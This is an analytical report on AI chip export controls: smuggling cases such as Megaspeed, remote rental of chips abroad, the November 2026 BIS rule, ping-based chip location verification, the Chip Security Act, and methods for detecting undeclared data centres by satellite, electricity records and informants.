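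If the allegations are true, the records correctly named the company that ordered the servers, and the lie was about where they would end up. Prosecutors say this company could not have stored or used so many servers. Comparing its orders with its floor space and electricity supply might have exposed the problem without any new technology.

Inspections are only useful if inspectors can tell a working server from a dummy. A broker told reporters that his $120 million order of servers for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions.

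These cases often involve a false buyer on the paperwork. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that from 2023 three defendants used the names of Thai companies as the supposed buyers of servers that were really going to China.

The main public evidence in the Megaspeed case is a count of chips. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company whose ownership C4ADS examined, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued servers at its sites containing the equivalent of only 86,000. The gap of 50,000 is 37% of the imports. A registry would involve the same comparison of expected and actual stock.

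A gap of that size justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. Some of the chips could have been in storage or in transit, or Nvidia's catalogue could have been incomplete. Epoch AI includes the whole gap, about 111,000 H100-equivalents, in its list of allegations, but its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list a month later. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own listing.

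Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that even then, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say any had taken place. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls.

Better records could have revealed the gap sooner, but they would not have made officials act on it. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Democratic lawmakers are examining how much influence Nvidia had over the Commerce Department's investigation. Enforcement has also been short of money. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls.

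### Renting a chip instead of smuggling it

An auditor can in principle detect smuggling because the records don't match the chips actually installed, but renting chips out creates no such mismatch. A data centre in Malaysia can import 10,000 chips with accurate papers, keep them all on site and rent them all to a company in Beijing, which sends its programs and data over the internet. A chip registry would show the correct owner and location, and the site would pass every inspection.

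Until recently this seemed to be legal. In October 2023 BIS forbade unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. As The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, BIS did not expressly say whether the ban covered chips whose computing power such an entity would rent. BIS had also advised cloud companies in general that selling computing capacity was outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The law firm WilmerHale quotes that advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

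ChinaTalk has estimated how much each source contributes to the computing power available to Chinese companies:

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

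By these median estimates, Chinese companies get more than twice as much computing power from renting as from smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 excludes rented capacity, so the two amounts can be added together.

ChinaTalk is also least confident in its figure for renting. Its analyst added up the known projects, then scaled the total up to account for undiscovered ones. The largest known project may be a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. He asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

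He also doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because data takes longer to travel over long distances. This objection seems weak, because the chips that train a model need fast connections to one another, but the engineers running the job can be on another continent.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close both leaks with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule also covers the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips in foreign factories.

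To reduce smuggling, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The administration had been working on controls for Malaysia and Thailand since the summer of 2025, when The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* reported a draft. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must list the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product and the quantity. This is a step towards a registry, although the reports record shipments rather than individual chips.

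For rented computing, BIS set a cap measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An exporter needs a licence if it knows chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the cap, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

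Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk that the cap would significantly reduce China's access, since leading models need thousands of chips or far more. Still, 757 H100s running at full speed could perform the roughly 10²⁵ operations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run in about 77 days, though at realistic speeds it might take six months or more. The cap also applies separately to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a Chinese company may be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

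The rule covers chips already abroad. A data centre that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies needs a licence even if its chips arrived lawfully. Data centres that were already renting more than that have 90 days to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

Enforcement depends mostly on due diligence. A chip seller has to collect evidence that the data centre has checked its own customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This is still tracking by paperwork, with one more layer of customers to check, and a shell company that can pose as a chip buyer can also pose as a customer renting computing from the data centre.

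BIS has made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories without its approval. McGuire says even Xiaomi, a phone maker, would need a licence to have TSMC make an advanced smartphone chip. The change is meant to prevent cases like Huawei's, in which TSMC reportedly made dies for the company's shell companies.

The main gap McGuire sees is that BIS regulates chip exports and transfers within foreign countries, but not the rental of chips that stay in the United States. He expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Johor to Northern Virginia unless the Commerce Department closes this gap. He also expects smugglers to move from the five newly restricted countries to others, such as Nepal or Bhutan.

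Lawyers doubt parts of the rule for other reasons. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate remote access in this way, because BIS had backed a bill to obtain that power, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed. BIS also claims that some past rentals already needed a licence, including those in which Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

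### What an international body would inherit

An international registry would face some of the same problems, since companies could still give it false destinations, hide their owners, or stage equipment for its inspectors. It would also miss rented computing unless it recorded who used the chips as well as who owned them. That would require collecting commercially sensitive information about cloud customers, which changes far more often than a chip's location.

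Other failures arise because the United States is trying to police other countries and needs their governments' help to investigate there. That help varies. Singapore arrested three people in a case involving $390 million worth of servers, according to CNAS. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). When a government is less willing to help, the United States can only apply pressure, and the new rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions.

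China has no reason to help enforce controls aimed at it. If it joined an international agreement, it would have to report the chips that arrived, and inspectors could compare its reports with those of the exporting countries. The agreement could also cover data centres in both Virginia and Johor, if the United States accepted inspections at home.

A treaty would probably be more stable, too. The United States reversed its policy on the H20 within three months, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the bureau. Companies have less reason to build their business around a rule they expect to change.

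The biggest difference may be the incentive to smuggle. Restricted chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth in the roughly three months when the H20 was off the market. If Chinese companies could buy chips legally as long as they declared them, most would have little reason to pay a smuggler. So the American figures probably overstate how much smuggling there would be under a registry that only recorded chips. If the agreement also limited how many chips each country could have, the incentive would return, and governments might have as much reason to cheat as companies do.

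Inspectors would need evidence that is harder to fake than a document or a label. The Chip Security Act is based on the reasoning that it would be harder to fake a signed reply from the chip itself than to set up a dummy server.

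## Checking where a chip is

Ping-based location verification relies on a digital signature that only a key stored inside the chip can produce. A trusted server sends the chip a message over the internet, times the signed reply, and calculates the farthest the chip could be from the server.

### Timing a signed reply

Each check has four steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that nobody could have predicted.
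2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the result.
3. The server stops its clock and checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer recorded when it made the chip.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server uses its own clock for both departure and arrival, so the chip's clock doesn't matter. The conversion in the last step is:

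distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. The nearest point of the Chinese mainland is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 22 milliseconds. A cautious verifier could assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which no signal can exceed. The chip could then be up to 1,500 km away, which still excludes China.

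A chip within a circle that size could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. Using more servers narrows down the location. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city, which rules out Singapore.

Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Cables take detours, routers hold up traffic and the chip needs time to sign, and the server can't distinguish these delays from travel time. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. An honest owner therefore wants a fast connection. The owner of a chip in China can't reduce its signal's travel time to Singapore below the physical minimum.

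This guarantee applies only to the maximum distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that some private links are faster than ordinary internet connections. A verifier who estimated distance from ordinary internet delays could therefore conclude that a chip is closer than it is.

The method is weakest close to a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply in less than 1.4 milliseconds, including the time the chip spent signing, to show that the chip was on the Vietnamese side.

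The timing locates a chip's secret key rather than the chip itself, so the method assumes that every chip has its own key and that nobody can copy it. If someone copied a key, the server might accurately measure the delay to the wrong machine.

### Pings compared with other methods

Satellite positioning can locate a device to within a few metres. But IAPS estimates that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, and satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

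A chip's network address isn't a reliable guide to its location either. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, had identified 32 restricted Nvidia chips on China Telecom's network. Lava could not determine where the chips physically were.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a study published in October 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five categories of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study.

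Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. This table sets the CSET verdicts beside IAPS's precision figures for the three kinds of geolocation:

| Method | Typical precision | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | The room the inspector is standing in | Yes |
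| Ping-based location verification | About 10 to 1,000 km | Yes |
| GPS | About 3 to 100 m | No |
| Network-based location | About 50 to 500 m in most cities | No |
| Mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory tools | Depends on the evidence the owner supplies | No |

Pings are by far the least precise of these methods, but enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in. For that purpose, a rough location that is hard to fake is more useful than an exact one that anybody can fake for $200.

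The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, modelling how much each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

That ranking is plausible, because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can ping another thousand chips for almost nothing. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. For comparison, $1 million is about a third of the price HSBC gives for one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Following up suspicious results would probably cost far more than running the system.

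The assumptions behind the scenarios matter more than the number of scenarios. Smugglers have not yet faced ping checks on a large scale, so any model has to assume what share of diverted chips the checks would expose. Feldgoise himself says pings have "serious limitations" and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. He expects pings to help investigators find suspicious cases and to make smuggling more expensive, but calls the exact deterrent effect "unknowable".

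### What a missing reply means

A quick, correctly signed reply is strong evidence that a chip is where it should be. Silence is much harder to interpret. A smuggled chip would probably be silent, but a chip also can't reply while it is switched off, broken, in a warehouse, on a ship, or in one of the data centres that deliberately have no internet connection.

Tracking chips in transit requires other methods. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. But a tracker in a shipment can't show where the chips are years later.

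Inspectors can still use silence to decide which chips to check. Suppose an operator should have 50,000 chips, but 500 are missing and another 1,000 are off for repairs. An inspector choosing at random from the full list would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If all the missing chips are silent, they make up a third of the 1,500 silent chips, and the inspector would have a 96% chance after asking the operator to produce just eight of those, chosen at random.

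Regulators would probably watch groups of chips, such as those bought by one customer or shipped by one company, as IAPS suggests. If a few chips at each site didn't respond, they could easily be under repair, but regulators would need an explanation if several thousand from the same order didn't respond.

Signed replies might have helped in the Megaspeed case, with its gap of 50,000 chips. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An outside auditor could have used the replies to test that claim without relying on either company's count.

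A sudden change in a chip's usual delay can also suggest that somebody has moved it. But IAPS points out that an internet provider might have rerouted the traffic, so this too is a reason to investigate rather than proof.

Coverage will be incomplete for years. Nvidia planned to offer its location software first on its Blackwell chips and was still exploring ways to support the older Hopper models, which include the H100, and Ampere models, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Buyers who already have smuggled chips also have no reason to install the software on them.

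The hardest problem is that the owner physically possesses the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract the secret key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but a registry would have to tell millions of chips apart.

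IAPS also accepts that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could manipulate delay-based checks. It argues that combining the checks with a central chip registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries. This seems reasonable for a broker who moves servers through shell companies, but it is less reassuring if a government is helping the broker.

Location checks can't close the rental loophole either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying a chip's user and use as separate tasks.

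### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on advanced chips exported from the United States. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill applied to two export categories covering high-performance AI chips and related equipment. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the location requirement.

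The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill does not mandate a specific technology and that companies could use periodic on-site audits for data centres without an internet connection. Companies rather than the government would have to prove that their chips were still in authorised places.

The industry objected to the cost and the principle of tracking. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated.

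ITI, which represents technology companies, objected to a government mandate for location verification. In a statement carried by Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, it accepted that companies could have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but said a mandate would make foreign customers suspect growing American control over their technology and push them towards other suppliers.

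Nvidia's actions have since weakened the argument about feasibility. Its location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional tool in December 2025. Nvidia later required it for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status. On 30 November 2026 it announced that AI cloud companies everywhere outside the United States would have to use it. Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte* reports Nvidia's claim that the system already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia counts "tens of millions" in service, so the system covers less than 1% of them.

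The rollout shows that the software can run on many chips, but not that it can withstand someone determined to cheat. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays The Register's reporting, explains that the software collects each chip's temperature, power use and network delay, signs the data with a certificate installed at the factory, and sends it to Nvidia. If the customer's machine measures the delay, a verifier has to trust that machine. Having a trusted server time the reply avoids this problem.

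Opponents also worry about security. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to a system. Nvidia denies this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the ping software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal its models, data or computations. It adds that Nvidia and other companies already collect much more invasive operational data on their customers.

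A server can time a chip's signed reply without being able to read data on the chip or shut it down, as supporters say. But the fear of a kill switch has some basis, because IAPS's report describes "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location a regulator could not verify. Adding region locking would be a separate decision, but one that is easier for a government to make once location checks are in place.

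Badly configured monitoring software can also leak information. Lava found the chips on China Telecom's network through one of Nvidia's monitoring tools, which outsiders can often reach, sometimes without a password. A location service that only signed challenges would expose much less than one that also reported temperature and power use.

The bill has advanced since the industry first objected to it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). The Senate then added a companion version to its annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not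 endorsed them.

In early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional negotiators needed to put the measure in the final defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to people familiar with the talks. Congress still had to pass the package before the measure could become law, but it has passed one every year for the last half century.

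Eastland describes the final requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. Inventory management tools failed the CSET team's security test, so if the Commerce Department accepts them on their own, exporters could comply without a check that is hard to fake. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that the department initially allow any method that meets all four of their criteria, which would let companies choose between pings and physical inspections.

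### When the verifier is an international body

American officials mainly need to know that an exported chip is not in a restricted country. IAPS considers this problem ready for a practical solution, but sees unresolved issues in locating chips more generally. An international registry would have to confirm that each chip was in its declared location, including in China. It would therefore need many more servers, some of them on Chinese territory, and would have to make sure that the host government had not interfered with them.

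Countries would also have to agree on who issues the keys. Nvidia installs the certificates in its own chips and checks the replies on its own servers, and the American government can regulate Nvidia. China would have little reason to trust this arrangement, nor would the United States have much reason to trust Huawei's signatures on Huawei's chips. An international body could send inspectors to watch manufacturers install the keys, perhaps at the packaging plants where the registry would first record each chip. For Chinese chips, this would again depend on access to Chinese factories.

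A state is a much more capable opponent than a smuggling ring because it can give its engineers unlimited access to chips on its territory and has power over the local networks that carry the replies. The registry might deter private smugglers, but IAPS does not claim that it would stop a state from deceiving the verifier.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system for parties that don't trust each other's chips. Guards, access controls and inspections make sure the equipment is installed correctly. Signing keys and tamper-evident seals can help, but the system never relies on them alone. The design is mainly for checking what chips compute, but the same caution about keys and seals applies to checking where chips are. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement to pings for American export controls,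 but between rival states inspections would have to be the main check.

Foreign customers might trust an international body more than they trust the US government. Servers run by several governments, using software that any member could inspect, would partly address ITI's complaint about American control. Members would still have to agree on who could see the results, because a list of chip locations would also show each country's AI capacity.

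Cooperation would be easiest where governments want to keep chips from the same buyers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests using location reports to help keep advanced hardware away from terrorist groups and rogue states. The United States and China could both want accurate information about a shipment to such a buyer, even if neither trusted what the other said about its own data centres.

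## Finding data centres that nobody declared

Pings and inspections both start from a list of chips, so an owner who never declares a data centre avoids them. An international body would therefore have to search for buildings full of unlisted chips, and its chances of finding one would depend mostly on the building's size.

### Three problems of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that if a group of chips is large enough to break an agreement, it must be under some form of control. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

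- *Preventing escape from the control regime* means making sure that nobody uses monitored chips for a forbidden purpose.
- *Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition* means making sure that every new chip goes into a monitored facility.
- *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding chips that already exist and that nobody has declared.

The paper then examines what happens to each policy as the compute needed for a violation falls. The point at which a policy stops working is its "enforcement breaking point".

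Preventing escape costs more at lower thresholds because more sites need monitoring, but it isn't much harder in principle. Inspectors already know where the chips are. They can watch the chips with cameras and measure their power use, and if doubts remain, the operator can switch off the whole building.

Preventing uncontrolled acquisition is also fairly reliable because so few factories can make the chips. If much simpler chips became good enough to violate an agreement, someone might be able to build a secret factory for them. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than a data centre that could violate the same agreement.

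Detection is different because the searcher doesn't know that the chips exist. As the data centres that matter get smaller, each one becomes less conspicuous and more ordinary buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection is the first of the three to fail.

This ranking covers only technical feasibility, not legal and political obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If China refused to let inspectors into SMIC's factories, the tracking of new chips could fail long before the limits of satellite imagery mattered.

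### How analysts find a large data centre

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched a public catalogue of large AI data centres, which now covers 96 sites, mostly in the United States. The catalogue shows how much outsiders can find without the power to demand information.

Epoch AI gets most of its leads from news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. Its analysts then look at satellite images. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse but frequent, and good enough to show newly cleared land. The analysts buy sharper images of promising sites.

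Leads on where to look matter because sharp satellite images are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million. In Mississippi, a news report narrowed the search for Amazon's data centres to a single county, where Epoch AI's analysts found cleared land and then buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

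Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. These features vary between countries. In China, for instance, the substation is often in its own building.

Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site uses, because nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure. Other estimates are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for the power used for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It once got an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building because it mistook another kind of cooler for cooling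 towers.

Backup generators usually run on diesel, so their owners in the United States normally need an air-quality permit. These permits are useful because they give the number of generators and their capacity. Many other countries publish less. Company announcements can mislead. The Federation of American Scientists compared them with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that the announcements did not always match the images.

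The same methods can work in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the first clearing of land in October 2023. In an image from June 2025, coloured streaks on some cooling fans indicated that they were spinning and that the first building was in use. For later buildings, analysts also looked at parked cars and a local government notice. They estimate that by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. But the site was not secret, since the builders had started work after an official ceremony.

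As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had cited 15% from an earlier version. So the earlier figure mostly reflected how much Epoch AI had searched by then. The remaining 54% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

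The catalogue is much weaker evidence about small sites. According to Epoch AI, the 96 data centres have a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment, or about 157 MW each on average. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together have significant computing power.

### Electricity records and informants

A government can also look for data centres in electricity companies' records. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night than during the day, while a data centre's use is high and nearly constant. This search needs the companies' cooperation, which a foreign inspector might not get.

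Employees and suppliers can also provide evidence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and point out that they have strong precedents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and private documents to look for hidden sites, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. Both approaches are less likely to work for a small data centre, which employs fewer people and buys less equipment.

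### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten assess four sizes of data centre. They allow about one kilowatt for each H100-equivalent, so 10,000 of them draw about 10 MW. The verdicts here assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Similar sites | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Other giant data centres, the biggest cryptocurrency mines | Yes |
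| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres, plus factories, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals | Mostly |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial electricity customers | No distinctive sign |

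The data centre counts are worldwide estimates from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The count of those above 10 MW is probably too low, since the study missed some company-owned and Chinese sites.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling is unusually large for the size of its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, but in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. That 3% is still a lot of buildings, but most of them have small rooftop units rather than tall towers on the ground.

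A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or a mid-sized office. One with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container, with cooling equipment like that on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Some sites in the difficult range could train serious models. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 H200s, which would draw roughly 3 MW by this rule of thumb.

Some proposed agreements would require inspectors to find even smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in eight proposals. The lowest is in Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft of an international agreement on superintelligence, which would require monitoring of any site with at least 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary servers. Satellites could not detect sites that small, so enforcement would have to depend on tracking the chips themselves.

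### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The point at which Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite detection fails depends heavily on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that tries to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are limited evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest of the four was only 3.2 MW, so the sample contained no sites between that size and 10 MW, and the results would fit a limit of 4 MW about as well as one of 10 MW. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, which is independent evidence for a limit in this range.

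The classifier must find every large data centre without raising too many false alarms. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings, ten of them secret data centres. If the classifier finds all ten but also flags 1% of the others, inspectors will have about 1,000 other buildings to rule out.

Electricity records could shorten that list. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling and power use as independent signals, so few ordinary buildings should show both. This seems too optimistic, since a large hospital can have big chillers and use power all night, and so show both signals.

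The limit could still be lower than 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. An agency could combine sharper images with intercepted messages and informants. Outsiders don't know how much this would help, and a government that used secret methods might be reluctant to show its evidence to an international body.

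The amount of computing power that a limit in megawatts covers also depends on the chips. Huawei's site at Horinger gets the equivalent of about 4,800 H100s from every 10 MW of computing equipment. On Epoch AI's figures, the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis gets nearly 12,000. Less efficient chips therefore make a Chinese site easier to find than an American one with the same computing power.

Data centres are also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. This implies that computing capacity per megawatt has grown by very roughly 40% a year. Even if satellites continue to find every site above 10 MW, the amount of computing capacity that a single undetected site could hold will grow.

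### When someone is trying to hide

All of this assumes that the owner isn't hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

An owner can keep a data centre out of electricity records by generating power on site. A government can refuse to let foreign aircraft fly over. Intercepting internet traffic may not help much either, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre, and the operator can cut the outside connection.

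Even cooling is not always visible. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in the same space.

Inspectors could use sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors to look for an underground site. The sensors have to be nearby, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. The owner could also dampen the vibrations. A state might also hide chips in a declared data centre, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking these buildings for hidden rooms.

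Data centres might also be hidden underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or imagery could reveal them. It notes that nobody had seriously investigated this before, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build them large enough to train leading models. Researchers have tested very few of the many ways they have proposed to hide a data centre.

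Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how many chips could be missing. Excluding chips whose owners researchers have identified or probably could identify, they put the number at around a million, almost certainly meaning H100-equivalents. No hidden cluster could be much larger than that.

This limit is loose because it allows for a secret site nearly as powerful as Colossus 2, the most powerful AI data centre in the catalogue, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The calculation also treats a chip with a known owner as accounted for. But Epoch AI estimates ownership largely from company finances, and a company in the estimates could still have some of its chips in an undeclared building.

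### Chips that exist when an agreement begins

The search would matter most when an agreement first took effect. Owners would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would look for the rest. If the authorities then tracked every new chip into a monitored facility, no new hidden capacity could appear, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that detection would be needed only at the start.

Secret sites would then lose computing power over time, because their owners could not replace chips as they failed. Inspectors who found nothing in the first year could try again in the second, perhaps with help from an employee who had since left the site. But this works only if tracking covers all chip production. If Chinese factories stayed outside the system, their output could supply new secret sites every year.

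Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for data centres. This is partly because developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites, each hard to find, and partly because so few companies make the chips. The small number of chipmakers is a good reason to track future production, but it doesn't help with chips sold before there was a registry.

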